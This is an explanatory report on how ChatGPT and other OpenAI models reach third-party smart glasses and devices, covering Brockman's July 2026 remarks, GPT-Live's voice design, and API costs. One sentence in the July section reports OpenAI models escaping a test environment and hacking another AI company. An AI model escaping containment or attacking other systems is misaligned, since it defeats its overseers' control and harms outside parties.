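# OpenAI's plan to put ChatGPT in smart glasses and other companies' devices

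## How OpenAI's models reached other companies' devices before July 2026

ChatGPT is an AI assistant that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Most people use it through a phone app or a web page, and they can type or talk to it. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in New York that the company wants the assistant on all kinds of devices, including smart glasses and wearables that other companies make. He announced no product, partner or date. OpenAI is also developing its own hardware with the designer Jony Ive, whose start-up io it bought in 2025.

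Small makers of smart glasses had been building ChatGPT or OpenAI models into their devices since at least early 2024, and Apple brought ChatGPT to the iPhone at the end of that year. This practice is known as third-party integration. What users get varies considerably between these products, even where the marketing uses the name "ChatGPT" for all of them.

### What smart glasses contain, and where a question goes

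Smart glasses are spectacles with microphones and speakers in the frame and, in many models, a camera or a display. The pairs Meta sells with the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica, from $299, are fairly typical. They have open-ear speakers (which play sound towards the ear without plugging it), several microphones, a camera, and a battery that lasts a little over eight hours. Other makers omit some of these features. The Even G2, from Even Realities, shows text in front of the wearer's eyes but has no front camera, according to Dezeen's *Even G2 smart glasses by Even Realities*.

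People use such glasses to get directions, send messages, translate speech or ask about whatever is in front of them. Blind and partially sighted wearers use them to read signs and menus. The market is still small compared with phones. According to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body*, more than two million pairs of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses had been sold, while Apple had shipped three billion iPhones by mid-2025.

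A spectacle frame has no room for the chips or battery that a large AI model needs, so most smart glasses depend on a companion app on the wearer's phone to reach the internet. If a wearer looks at a menu in Lisbon and asks what the second dish is, the microphones record the question and the camera, if there is one, takes a picture. The glasses send both over Bluetooth to the app, which forwards them to a server through the phone's internet connection. An AI model there produces an answer, which returns by the same path, and the wearer hears it through the speakers or reads it on the display. Even Realities says the G2's translation feature works this way, with the voice going by Bluetooth to the company's app, which uses the cloud to translate it.

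The final link to an OpenAI model is an API (application programming interface), through which another company's software sends requests and gets answers back. A device maker can chain several models, so that one turns speech into text, another writes the answer and a third reads it aloud, or use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI sells models for both designs. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which transcribes speech while someone is talking, and GPT-Realtime-2, which holds spoken conversations.

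To use the API, a maker needs a key, which works like a password tied to its billing account. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to keep the key on their own server. In the guide's web browser example, the server uses the key to get a short-lived pass for each session and sends a scrambled user ID with the request. A glasses app needs the same protection, because anyone who extracted a key from the app could run up the maker's bill. This arrangement lets OpenAI charge the right company and tell wearers apart, but the scrambled ID alone doesn't reveal a wearer's name or ChatGPT account.

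ChatGPT, or a model from the same family, can reach a device in three ways. The wearer can run the ordinary ChatGPT phone app and use the device as a headset. The maker can have its own assistant call an OpenAI model through the API (*model access*). Or the device can connect to the user's own ChatGPT account, with its history and paid plan (*account access*).

### The ChatGPT app, with the glasses as a headset

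Smart glasses can serve as a headset for ChatGPT without a deal with OpenAI or any work by the maker. Glasses with speakers and microphones pair with a phone much as wireless earphones do, so the wearer can open ChatGPT, start a voice conversation and put the phone away. A writer for BGR thought Solos's AirGo Vision glasses would work this way with Advanced Voice Mode, then ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, even without their cameras. The writer had not tested this, but it requires little more of the glasses than a phone call does.

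The user gets ChatGPT itself, with their past conversations and existing plan, and either pays OpenAI directly or uses the free version. OpenAI keeps the conversation according to the user's account settings. The maker of the glasses supplies a microphone and a speaker and doesn't need to know what the conversation is about.

A headset connection carries only sound, so ChatGPT can't see through the camera in the glasses or put text on their display. The wearer will also usually have to take out the phone to start the conversation, which loses some of the convenience of wearing smart glasses. To ask about the menu in Lisbon, the wearer would have to read it aloud or photograph it with the phone.

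### The maker's own assistant, with an OpenAI model behind it

Model access solves the camera problem, because the maker controls the glasses and the companion app and can send OpenAI whatever the hardware records. An early example is Frame, a pair of glasses from the start-up Brilliant Labs. In February 2024, buyers could preorder it for $349, or $448 with prescription lenses (Domus, 2024). Its companion app, Noa, used OpenAI's GPT API to analyse images and Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, for translation. The glasses did little of the computing, and the GPT model ran on OpenAI's servers, although Domus reported that most of the computing happened on the phone.

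Brilliant Labs was unusually open about how Frame worked, publishing both the hardware plans and the code. The app was free but had a daily limit on requests, because each one went to an outside API. The founder said that a subscription without the limit was coming, and that nobody would have to pay just to use the hardware. A company that sells glasses this way is paid once for each pair but owes its supplier money every time a customer asks something. It can build that cost into the price, ration requests or charge a subscription, and Brilliant Labs was planning to do at least the last two.

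Solos also put ChatGPT in its AirGo Vision smart glasses. HotHardware's *Solos Launches AirGo Vision Smart Glasses With ChatGPT* gave a starting price of $300 at launch and noted that an earlier Solos line, Argon, already had ChatGPT integration. In Australia the glasses cost A$477, compared with A$449 for the Ray-Ban Meta pair, according to ChannelNews' *New Solos Smart Glasses Are Powered By ChatGPT*. A wearer could ask about people, objects and text in view of the camera, have text translated or get directions to a nearby landmark. The battery and touch controls are in the hinges, so the wearer can swap the camera front for a plain one, according to Cult of Mac. The glasses need an iPhone or Android phone with the Solos app to work.

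HotHardware wrote that the AirGo Vision had ChatGPT built in, while ChannelNews and Cult of Mac more precisely named the model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The difference matters to buyers who already use ChatGPT, because the OpenAI model that answers through the Solos app lacks their earlier conversations, and a ChatGPT subscription does not improve it. The maker chooses the model, decides when to replace it, and can switch to another company's. Solos said the AirGo Vision could work with AI other than OpenAI's.

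With model access, the user's data passes through two companies. The device maker's app collects the question and the picture under the maker's privacy policy, and OpenAI then processes the request as the maker's supplier. For its real-time voice API, OpenAI applies its privacy commitments to business customers and requires developers to make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. It also runs automatic checks on these sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks its rules on harmful content. A user's ChatGPT privacy settings don't apply to any of this, so someone who has told ChatGPT not to train on their conversations would have to check the glasses maker's policy separately.

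### A translation model on unnamed glasses

The most recent example from before July 2026 has the weakest evidence. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI released gpt-realtime-translate, a model that translates speech aloud while the speaker is still talking and produces a running transcript. It accepts more than 70 languages and produces speech in 13. On May 29, Brockman posted that the model was running on smart glasses, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Realtime Translate debuts on wearables* (2026), a short digest of his post.

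The maker of the glasses is unknown. Blockchain.News did not name one, and OpenAI's announcement three weeks earlier had not mentioned glasses. Its examples were Deutsche Telekom, which was testing the model for customer support, and the video site Vimeo, which used it to translate a product education video as it played. Brockman's post is good evidence that somebody had got the model working on a pair of glasses, but it does not show that anyone could buy them. The digest also says that processing on the device keeps sensitive audio local, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, since that offers the model through the API. If the glasses used the API, the audio left the device, and this was a case of model access, like Frame and the AirGo Vision.

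Translation suits glasses better than most things an assistant can do. The wearer's hands are free, the speakers are already at the ear, and glasses with a display could also show the transcript. But conversations can be lopsided, because the model translates from 70 or more languages into only 13. A traveller whose own language is among the 13 can follow a speaker of any of the 70 or more, but the model can speak the traveller's reply in the other person's language only if that language is also one of the 13.

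OpenAI charges developers $0.034 a minute for the model, or about $2 an hour, which helps explain why Brilliant Labs put a daily limit on its app. A customer who used translation for half an hour a day would cost a maker $349, the price of a pair of Frame glasses, in a little over eleven months. OpenAI's sample code sets one output language per session, so translating both sides of a conversation would presumably take two sessions and cost twice as much. A large maker might negotiate a discount, but at these list prices a company selling $300 glasses probably wouldn't offer unlimited live translation for free.

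### A connection to the user's account: ChatGPT in Siri

Account access would change who pays, since subscribers could use a plan they have already bought. The main example before July 2026 was on Apple's phones, tablets and computers. OpenAI announced a partnership with Apple in June 2024, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. Apple added ChatGPT to its voice assistant Siri that December. The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI functions, and also works in its writing tools and in visual intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees.

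Apple's connection to ChatGPT is off until the user turns it on, according to Apple's December 2025 notice, *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. After that, requests that mention ChatGPT by name go straight to it. For other requests, under the system Apple described at the time, software checked whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer, and Siri asked the user before passing the request on.

Signing in to a ChatGPT account is optional, and the product is quite different without one. OpenAI then receives the request, any attachment, and a few details such as the time zone, language and device type. Apple hides the user's IP address and passes on only an approximate location. OpenAI may not train its models on the request, and may not keep it unless the law requires it to. The service is free and in effect anonymous, much like model access on the Solos glasses.

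Once the user signs in, requests are saved in their ChatGPT history and they can use the capabilities of their plan, as OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* explains. According to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, the user's existing ChatGPT settings then apply, so OpenAI can keep the conversations and, unless the user has opted out, train on them. Apple still collects some information, including the number and approximate size of the requests and, for questions that go through Siri, information about the request itself. Signed-in use is more valuable to OpenAI because it provides a record of the conversation and a customer who might upgrade, while anonymous use brings in very little to offset the cost of answering.

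Few people used Apple's ChatGPT integration, which OpenAI said in a September 2026 court filing had "dramatically underperformed". MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says OpenAI had hoped for a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and a rise in subscriptions. A month after launch, OpenAI cut its forecast of extra weekly users. One reason it gave was the default setting, which required users to go through several steps to switch ChatGPT on. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) also mentions this obstacle. Apple refused OpenAI's request for two years of exclusivity and later turned to Google's Gemini models for a rebuilt Siri.

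OpenAI had a motive to play the partnership down, because a deal that hardly anyone used would do little to shut out rivals. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that they colluded to shut out competitors. Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* that OpenAI made these statements in that case, while asking the court to rule before trial. The cut in the forecast is better evidence than OpenAI's descriptions of the partnership in court, because OpenAI made the cut around January 2025, about seven months before xAI sued. The low use also fits a May 2026 Android Authority report, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI's own studies had found Apple customers far more likely to open the separate ChatGPT app than to use the version inside Apple's software. That story also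 came largely from OpenAI's side, while the company was weighing legal action against Apple.

It is less clear why people stayed away. OpenAI's executives blamed Apple for hiding the feature and promoting it badly. TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’* reports that OpenAI also alleged that barely anyone used Apple Intelligence. If so, better placement within it might not have helped much. The built-in version also competed with ChatGPT's own app, which was free, better known and easy to open from its icon. Glasses have no such icon, so an assistant built into them would face less competition from its own app, though the maker would have just as much power over the defaults.

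Apple has since made ChatGPT easier to overlook. Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple planned to let competing services into Siri as well. In the Siri app of iOS 27, the iPhone software Apple previewed in June 2026, Siri is the default, and users reach ChatGPT by holding a finger on the text field and choosing it from a pop-up (Mendes, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, 2026). On the Mac, Siri no longer suggests ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) reported that users must ask for ChatGPT by name and cannot set it as the default assistant.

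Among devices worn on the face, Apple's Vision Pro headset came closest to offering ChatGPT account access, since Apple lists its operating system, visionOS, among the software with the ChatGPT connection. Smart glasses had nothing comparable. When Brockman spoke in July 2026, some glasses already used OpenAI's models, but only indirectly, which worked less well than a direct connection would, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI хоче інтегрувати ChatGPT в розумні окуляри сторонніх розробників* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his remarks to the technology site CNET. Google, meanwhile, was preparing to build its assistant, Gemini, into Android XR, its operating system for glasses and headsets.

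## July 2026: what OpenAI said about glasses and other makers' devices

Brockman made his remarks about glasses at a roundtable for journalists in New York on Thursday, July 23, 2026. That day, OpenAI had added ChatGPT Voice, its feature for spoken conversation, to the ChatGPT desktop app. This let office workers talk to their AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, places the roundtable on the day of this launch. *OpenAI将打造“贾维斯”式语音助手，未来有望登陆第三方智能眼镜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), gives the same date. One summary gives July 24, which is probably wrong, because Fortune published its first article from a New York roundtable with Brockman at 7:49 that morning.

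Brockman discussed several subjects besides devices. Forlini's first article, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers his comments on OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, a possible US ban on Chinese models, and the cost of running open-source models. It does not mention glasses. Her later newsletter quotes him on voice but not on other companies' devices.

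CNET is therefore the main source for the glasses remarks. InternetUA wrote that Brockman made them to CNET at the event, so he may have been answering its reporter's question. Within three days, sites in China, Russia and Ukraine had published their own versions of CNET's story. Their agreement on most points is weak confirmation because they all draw on CNET. Fortune offers a better check, since both it and CNET report, in very similar terms, that Brockman predicted the end of clicking and typing. This is some reason to trust the rest of CNET's account.

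### Integration with other devices, and APIs at an early stage

According to IT之家, Brockman said that OpenAI cared a great deal about integration with other devices and services, and that this was an important use for its API, which he said anyone could connect to. He said OpenAI wanted to pursue such plans, but the APIs that might support them were still at a very early stage. He thought the voice assistant should be a single interface that people find on all their devices. The Shift's newsletter *OpenAI More Interested In Devices Now* quotes him briefly in English, saying that OpenAI was "very interested" in bringing ChatGPT to wearables and that it should become "the interface" across devices.

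When Brockman mentioned early APIs, OpenAI already had an API that device makers could use. Brilliant Labs had built its Frame glasses on it more than two years before. Brockman must have meant something further, but it is unclear from the reports of the briefing what that was.

He could have meant that developers would be able to use the models behind ChatGPT Voice, which can listen and speak at the same time. This would give glasses makers a better voice for their own assistants, but it would still be model access. Or he could have meant that glasses would be able to connect to the wearer's ChatGPT account, as Apple's devices could. His comment about a single interface fits account access better. If the glasses have no record of a conversation the wearer had with ChatGPT on a laptop that morning, the wearer is in effect using two assistants. But this is an inference from one sentence, and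 he may only have meant that talking to a computer should work much the same everywhere.

An API that only provides a model is also easier to open to anyone. A start-up that calls a model gets answers to the questions it sends, but one whose glasses connect to customers' ChatGPT accounts might get access to years of private conversations, and OpenAI would have reason to check who it was dealing with. Brockman said that anyone could connect and that the assistant should be the same everywhere, but it may be hard to achieve both.

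### Separating the voice assistant from Codex

Brockman also talked about Codex, OpenAI's agent that writes software and can operate a whole computer. The voice assistant was tied to the Codex app at the time, but he said that it did not have to be and that keeping it that way made little sense, according to IT之家. The coverage uses inconsistent names for these products. Reports based on CNET's story call the assistant "ChatGPT Live", apparently combining ChatGPT Voice with GPT-Live, the name of the models it runs on. They also refer to the Codex app where Fortune refers to the ChatGPT desktop app.

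This matters for glasses because people mostly wear them away from their desks, when they can't use a voice assistant that works only inside a desktop program. If OpenAI separated the assistant from the program, the wearer could ask it through the glasses to find a document and email it to a colleague, and Codex would do the work on a computer at home. Brockman did not give this example in any of the reports, but it follows from what he said about the two products.

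Jin (2026), in *Создатели ChatGPT готовят ответ Джарвису из «Железного человека»*, a report for the Russian site iXBT, describes the long-term aim as an assistant that opens programs and completes complex tasks without human help. Jin says Brockman compared it to Jarvis, the AI that runs Tony Stark's house and suit in the *Iron Man* films, while IT之家 attributes the comparison to OpenAI in general. InternetUA adds that the assistant should eventually be able to control other companies' apps. Such an assistant would need many more permissions than one that can only answer questions, but it would be far more useful on glasses, which offer few other ways to operate an app.

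### The prediction about clicking and typing

Brockman was most definite about voice. Forlini quotes him as saying that people would come to see that "this phase of us clicking and typing is a phase". He said nobody did it a hundred years ago and predicted that in a couple of years nobody would want to. That prediction about people's habits was the closest he came to giving a date for anything related to devices. The versions based on CNET's story are milder. InternetUA reports him as saying that the keyboard will gradually become less necessary, and Jin that typing and clicking will become a relic over time.

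Some evidence suggests that people are moving towards speech. Forlini reports that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has fitted four desks with microphones for dictation, and that some of its investors think typing slows them down. They use the dictation program Wispr Flow, which also has users at 450 of the Fortune 500 companies, though this means only that somebody at each company dictates. Brockman's prediction goes much further than dictation, which still produces text that people read and correct on a screen.

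Forlini was sympathetic but doubted that voice could completely replace typing. She thought detailed editing, code review, research and writing instructions for AI would be very difficult by voice alone, and noted that writing things down can help people think. This is a good objection to what Brockman said about computers in general, but it matters less for glasses because hardly anyone would use them for detailed editing.

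Her other worry is more serious for glasses. The investors at Menlo sometimes feel awkward talking to a computer in an open-plan office, and Wispr's solution is to let people whisper. Someone wearing glasses on a train or in a waiting room has the same problem among strangers, and may not want them to hear a question about a medical appointment. A phone user can type instead, but someone wearing glasses would have to take out their phone unless the glasses have a silent way to enter text.

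### OpenAI's own hardware

Brockman was vague about the devices OpenAI is making itself. According to IT之家, he said they might not follow the approach of existing wearables. He also said OpenAI was working on a problem that others had long neglected, and had an angle that other products might not have covered. He doesn't name the problem in any of the reports. InternetUA put the claim more strongly, writing that OpenAI expected to show approaches no other company in the market had used. About a week later, Brockman said in an interview that a "family of devices" was "coming soon", again without giving a release date, according to Android Authority's *Not just one* (2026).

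A company deciding whether to build ChatGPT into its glasses would want to know if OpenAI was going to sell glasses too. Brockman's comments left this unclear, because a different approach from existing wearables could mean either another kind of product or glasses that work differently from those on sale.

### What ChatGPT would need on another company's glasses

CNET said that for deeper access to glasses, ChatGPT would need to work in the background through a paired device, receive input from the camera and other sensors, be controlled mainly by voice, and have access to the user's account.

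The paired device is usually a phone. Phone operating systems limit what an app can do when it isn't on the screen, and an assistant on glasses would be of little use if it stopped when the phone locked. The camera matters because people wearing glasses often ask about what they are looking at, such as the menu in Lisbon. Voice has to be the main control because most glasses have only a button or a touch-sensitive strip. With access to the account, the assistant might already have a record that the person reading the menu is allergic to shellfish.

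Glasses already used OpenAI's technology in two ways, but neither met all four needs. Glasses used as a headset for the ChatGPT app had the user's account but lacked the camera. The AirGo Vision and other glasses with access to OpenAI's models had the camera, but without the account. Only OpenAI can give a device maker access to a user's ChatGPT account. The other three needs depend largely on the device maker and the company behind the phone's operating system.

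InternetUA also mentions the camera and adds that Brockman called this approach fundamental for OpenAI. That is doubtful, because IT之家 reports his comments on integration at greater length and includes nothing from him about cameras. InternetUA also took its story from another site, so its account is at least one step further from CNET. The list is better read as CNET's own sensible analysis of what the idea would require, since OpenAI did not promise any of the four items.

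### What OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI did not announce an API for wearables at the briefing. It did not name any glasses that would support ChatGPT or any company that had agreed to make them, and it gave no date or price. The July reports also do not mention the unnamed glasses that Brockman posted about in May.

Very little had changed for a glasses maker by the next morning. It could still use OpenAI's existing models, as Solos and Brilliant Labs had done. It now knew that OpenAI's president wanted a closer arrangement, which might be a reason to contact the company or to put off signing an exclusive deal with a rival. It could not start designing a product around the new APIs, because it did not know what they would do or whether customers could use their own ChatGPT subscriptions. If customers couldn't, better voice models might raise the maker's running costs, because people would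 probably talk to them for longer.

### How the press reported the remarks

Some news outlets presented Brockman's interest as a coming product. On July 25, the Turkish newspaper Sabah announced in the headline of *OpenAI’dan giyilebilir teknoloji hamlesi* (2026) that ChatGPT was coming to smart glasses. In the line below, it wrote a little more cautiously that OpenAI was preparing to bring its AI to wearable technology. The Shift wrote that "ChatGPT is headed to wearables", but represented Brockman's remarks fairly by adding in the same sentence that OpenAI was "very interested" and that the APIs were in the future.

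Other outlets were more accurate. InternetUA and Jin wrote in their headlines that OpenAI wanted to put ChatGPT in other makers' glasses, which is about all the evidence supports. IT之家 wrote only that the assistant might reach glasses in future, but its headline stated as fact that OpenAI would build an assistant like Jarvis.

The difference between "wants to" and "is coming" matters most to people who own smart glasses or are about to buy a pair, because an "is coming" headline suggests that their glasses will get ChatGPT if they wait. Brockman said nothing about existing glasses, and an assistant that needs the camera and the user's account would require work from both the maker and OpenAI. InternetUA's headline was careful, but its article still ended by calling convenient AI support in smart glasses a matter of the near future, based on what developers had been doing in 2025 rather than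 on any timetable from Brockman.

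## July to September 2026: the voice model and its release to developers

Voice is the main control on most smart glasses, so an assistant on them depends almost entirely on the model that listens and speaks. An assistant that answers slowly or interrupts the user is a bigger problem on glasses than on a phone.

On July 8, 2026, about two weeks before Brockman's briefing, OpenAI replaced that model in ChatGPT with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI added GPT-Live to the ChatGPT desktop app on July 23 and released it to other companies through the API on September 10.

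### Why earlier voice assistants were slow and interrupted people

The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, one wrote a reply and one read it aloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), this made the responses slow and stilted, and information could get lost between the models. For example, a transcript doesn't usually show that the speaker sounded unsure.

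Each step adds some delay. When the wearer in Lisbon asks what the second dish is, the system has to wait until the question is probably over, then pass it through all three models. The wearer may hear nothing during this time and, without a screen, can't easily tell a slow answer from a lost connection.

Interruptions cause more trouble. The wearer might say, "No, the one below that," partway through an answer. The model reading aloud takes in no sound, so other software has to detect the new speech, stop the playback, cancel the rest of the answer and start the chain again. It also has to work out how much the wearer heard, or the text model will continue as if the wearer had heard the whole answer. Developers often have to write this coordination themselves, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Tony Stoyanov, the technology chief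 of a company whose software talks to patients, says in the announcement that replacing such a chain with GPT-Live-1 removed 23,000 lines of code.

Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's later voice feature, used a single model that both took in and produced sound. It was faster, but it still waited for the user to finish and relied on silence to tell when they had. A short pause or background noise could make it start talking too early. This would be especially annoying on glasses, because people out walking often stop mid-question to look at something or let someone pass. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that the feature also ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, so by July 2026 people who spoke to ChatGPT were getting a much older model than people who typed.

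### How GPT-Live listens, speaks and delegates

In telecom, a full-duplex connection carries sound in both directions at once, as the education company DeepLearning.AI explains in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. A telephone works this way, while people on walkie-talkies have to take turns.

GPT-Live processes incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking. Many times a second, it can start speaking, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It doesn't need a silence to mark the end of a question. If the wearer talks over an answer to say "no, the one below that", the model receives the correction while it is still speaking. It can also say "mhmm" while someone is talking.

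GPT-Live passes harder work, such as a web search or a question that needs longer reasoning, to a separate text model called the backend model. OpenAI calls this delegation. For example, if a wearer asks whether a restaurant is open on Sunday, GPT-Live sends the request to the backend model, which searches the web and returns the opening hours as text. During the search, the wearer can add that they want a table outside, and GPT-Live can respond. When the result arrives, GPT-Live says it in its own words.

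In ChatGPT, OpenAI chooses the backend, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. A company using the API chooses its own, and OpenAI's delegation guide describes two ways to connect it. In the first, OpenAI runs the backend and passes the conversation to it automatically. In the second, the company runs the backend and can check each result before the wearer hears it. The second takes more work because GPT-Live signals only that the backend is needed, so the company's software has to work out what the wearer wants from a transcript that may contain mistakes.

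A maker that runs its own backend can use any company's model there. Glasses could therefore have OpenAI's voice and a competitor's answers, and buyers could not tell from a GPT-Live label whose model was answering. The choice also affects safety. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, so if a maker uses another company's model, the work depends on that company's safety training. OpenAI checks what the user and GPT-Live say during the conversation, and can redirect or end it.

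Interrupting GPT-Live stops its speech, but the backend keeps working on the request. If a wearer asks for a table for Friday and then changes it to Thursday, the Friday booking may still go through unless the device maker's software cancels it. OpenAI leaves permissions, confirmations and cancellations to the device maker.

### From the ChatGPT app to the API

On July 8, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live on iPhones, Android phones and the web. Subscribers got GPT-Live-1, and free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. OpenAI said more than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT, though this included people who only dictated text.

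Anyone who already used smart glasses as a headset for the ChatGPT app could get the new voice in July without the maker of the glasses doing anything. Makers of glasses with their own assistants had to wait until September. Until then, the best OpenAI voice model they could buy was GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI had released that model on July 6, and it still handled conversation in turns.

The July version lacked features that matter for glasses. It did not work with video or screen sharing, so people who wanted to show ChatGPT something through a phone camera while talking had to use the older voice mode. It also did not support connected apps and plugins at first, according to the technology site Thurrott (2026).

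OpenAI had said on July 8 that it planned to bring GPT-Live to the API soon. Brockman was probably referring at least partly to this plan when he said two weeks later that the APIs for other companies' devices were at an early stage. The September release fits the more modest reading of his remarks, since it gave device makers a better voice but no account access.

The release also partly separated the voice from the Codex app, which Brockman had said made sense. OpenAI's announcement included a code sample that connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, so a developer could talk to Codex from a different product. The sample gives Codex read-only access to files on the developer's own system. Controlling a home computer through smart glasses would require considerably more than this.

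### How well it works

OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a model handles pauses, changes of speaker, interruptions and short acknowledgements such as "yeah". Problems with these made the older models frustrating to talk to, so this is the most relevant result for glasses. OpenAI also tested how the model reacts to background speech and to users who turn to speak to someone else.

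GPT-Live-1 also ranked first on Tau3, which tests whether a voice assistant can complete customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. A separate part of the test has 97 banking tasks, in which the assistant has to find information and use account tools. OpenAI ran GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, as the backend. The ranking therefore reflects both models, and a device maker that uses a cheaper, weaker backend can't count on the same result.

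Speak, which makes a language-learning app, found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Learners often pause to search for a word, and a system that treats silence as the end of a turn keeps cutting them off. Most people pause less in their own language, so they would probably notice a smaller improvement. Yelp, the business review company, reported better handling of restaurant calls but gave no figure.

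Willison, an experienced user outside OpenAI and its customers, found the model "very impressive" after using a preview on his iPhone for a few weeks. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with OpenAI's own July comparisons, in which people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode after five- to ten-minute conversations.

None of these results comes from smart glasses. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 copes better with background noise, and invites people to try its demo in a coffee shop or on a city street. Glasses are harder than a phone in some ways. Nearly everything a caller says on the phone is meant for the other end of the line, but someone wearing glasses at a restaurant also talks to the waiter, and the microphones pick up the waiter's answers. OpenAI's tests with background speech and side conversations cover part of this problem, but not the quality of the microphones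 in a particular frame or the extra delay when sound travels over Bluetooth to the phone and back.

### What it costs to run on $300 glasses

OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for the voice layer, the part that listens and speaks. A customer who uses it for 20 minutes a day would cost the maker of the glasses $1 a day, or about $30 a month and $720 over two years. That is more than twice the price of a $300 pair of glasses. At five minutes a day, the two-year cost would be about $180, or 60% of the price.

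OpenAI explained in its October cost guide that the charge also covers time when both sides are silent or the backend is working, and that muting the microphone does not stop it. Glasses that stayed connected for 12 hours a day would cost $36 a day, even if the wearer hardly spoke.

By late November, OpenAI had added a cheaper standby rate of $0.02 a minute, which appears in its price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The lower rate applies while the model is paused but the connection stays open. OpenAI still charges the full rate for silence until a timeout expires. Standby makes all-day connection less expensive, but at these prices a maker of $300 glasses still couldn't afford to include it:

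| Use per day | Voice cost per day | Time until the cost reaches $300 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | $0.25 | 1,200 days |
| 20 minutes | $1 | 300 days |
| 12 hours connected, with 20 minutes active and the rest on standby | $15 | 20 days |
| 12 hours connected, all active | $36 | just over 8 days |

A maker can avoid most of this by closing the session after each conversation. But a closed session can't hear the wearer, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, so the wearer has to press a button or the device has to detect speech or a wake word by itself. If the device listens for speech, it must keep its microphone on and store the first few words while the new session connects, so that the wearer doesn't have to repeat them. With the recommended type of connection, OpenAI also charges for 15 seconds of voice time, or 1.25 cents, when a session opens, then credits that amount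 towards the conversation. Asking 40 very short questions in a day, each in its own session, would cost about 50 cents.

The backend costs extra. Suppose the 20 minutes a day include ten questions for the backend. For each one, the backend model reads 10,000 tokens (small pieces of text) and writes 500, and half the questions need a web search at one cent each. With GPT-6 Luna, the small model that OpenAI suggests trying first, this adds about $2 a month. With GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI suggests for more complex work, it adds $9. With GPT-6 Astra, the backend in the Tau3 test, it adds about $39, which is more than the voice itself costs.

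These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and a model that reasons at length before answering would write more than 500 tokens. The figures are consistent with an example in OpenAI's October guide, where a 90-second conversation costs 7.5 cents for the voice and 2 cents for the backend. At that ratio, 20 minutes a day would cost about $8 a month for the backend and $38 in total.

The older GPT-Realtime-2.1 may suit some glasses better. OpenAI charges for it by the amount of audio it receives and produces, and its software can filter out silence so that it isn't billed. At list prices, a minute of conversation split evenly between the wearer and the assistant costs a little under 5 cents, excluding the cost of reprocessing earlier parts of the conversation. A smaller version costs about 1.5 cents. The full-size model is therefore not cheap for steady conversation, but it would cost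 far less than GPT-Live for a wearer who keeps the connection open and speaks occasionally. The glasses maker would have to accept an assistant that takes turns in conversation.

Any maker that chose GPT-Live would probably need a subscription or a daily limit, as Brilliant Labs did with Frame. A maker with many customers would also need OpenAI to raise the limit on simultaneous conversations. *GPT-Live 1*, OpenAI's documentation page for the model, lists a limit of 25 for the lowest paid tier and 500 for the highest, so a maker whose glasses stayed connected all day could serve at most 500 wearers at once.

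### Cameras and accounts in the API

In its September announcement, OpenAI discussed voice-enabled apps, business workflows and phone calls, but did not mention wearables, camera input or users' ChatGPT accounts. The companies in OpenAI's *GPT-Live partner integrations* have a similar focus. LiveKit, for instance, makes software for voice applications, and Twilio connects phone calls.

A maker can still use GPT-Live on glasses, because the companion app only has to carry sound to and from the model. OpenAI's connection guide shows that this is again model access, in which the wearer never signs in to ChatGPT and the maker pays.

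GPT-Live-1 accepts sound and text but not images or video, so it can't process an image of the menu in Lisbon. A maker could get around this by running its own backend. When the wearer asks about the second dish, the companion app would take a picture and send it with the question to GPT-6 Luna or Sol, both of which accept images. GPT-Live would then speak the answer. This should work for single questions, though the voice model never receives the picture and can't track what the wearer is looking at from moment to moment. The older GPT-Realtime-2.1 accepts images directly, which is another reason for a maker of camera glasses to consider it.

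The lack of account access is harder to get around. ChatGPT Voice can use what ChatGPT remembers about the user, but a session in the API starts with no history unless the maker supplies it. A maker can provide up to 128 earlier messages, within a limit on their total length, or store a conversation and let the wearer continue it within 30 days. The glasses could then remember a shellfish allergy the wearer had mentioned to them, but not one mentioned only to ChatGPT.

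### Additions since September

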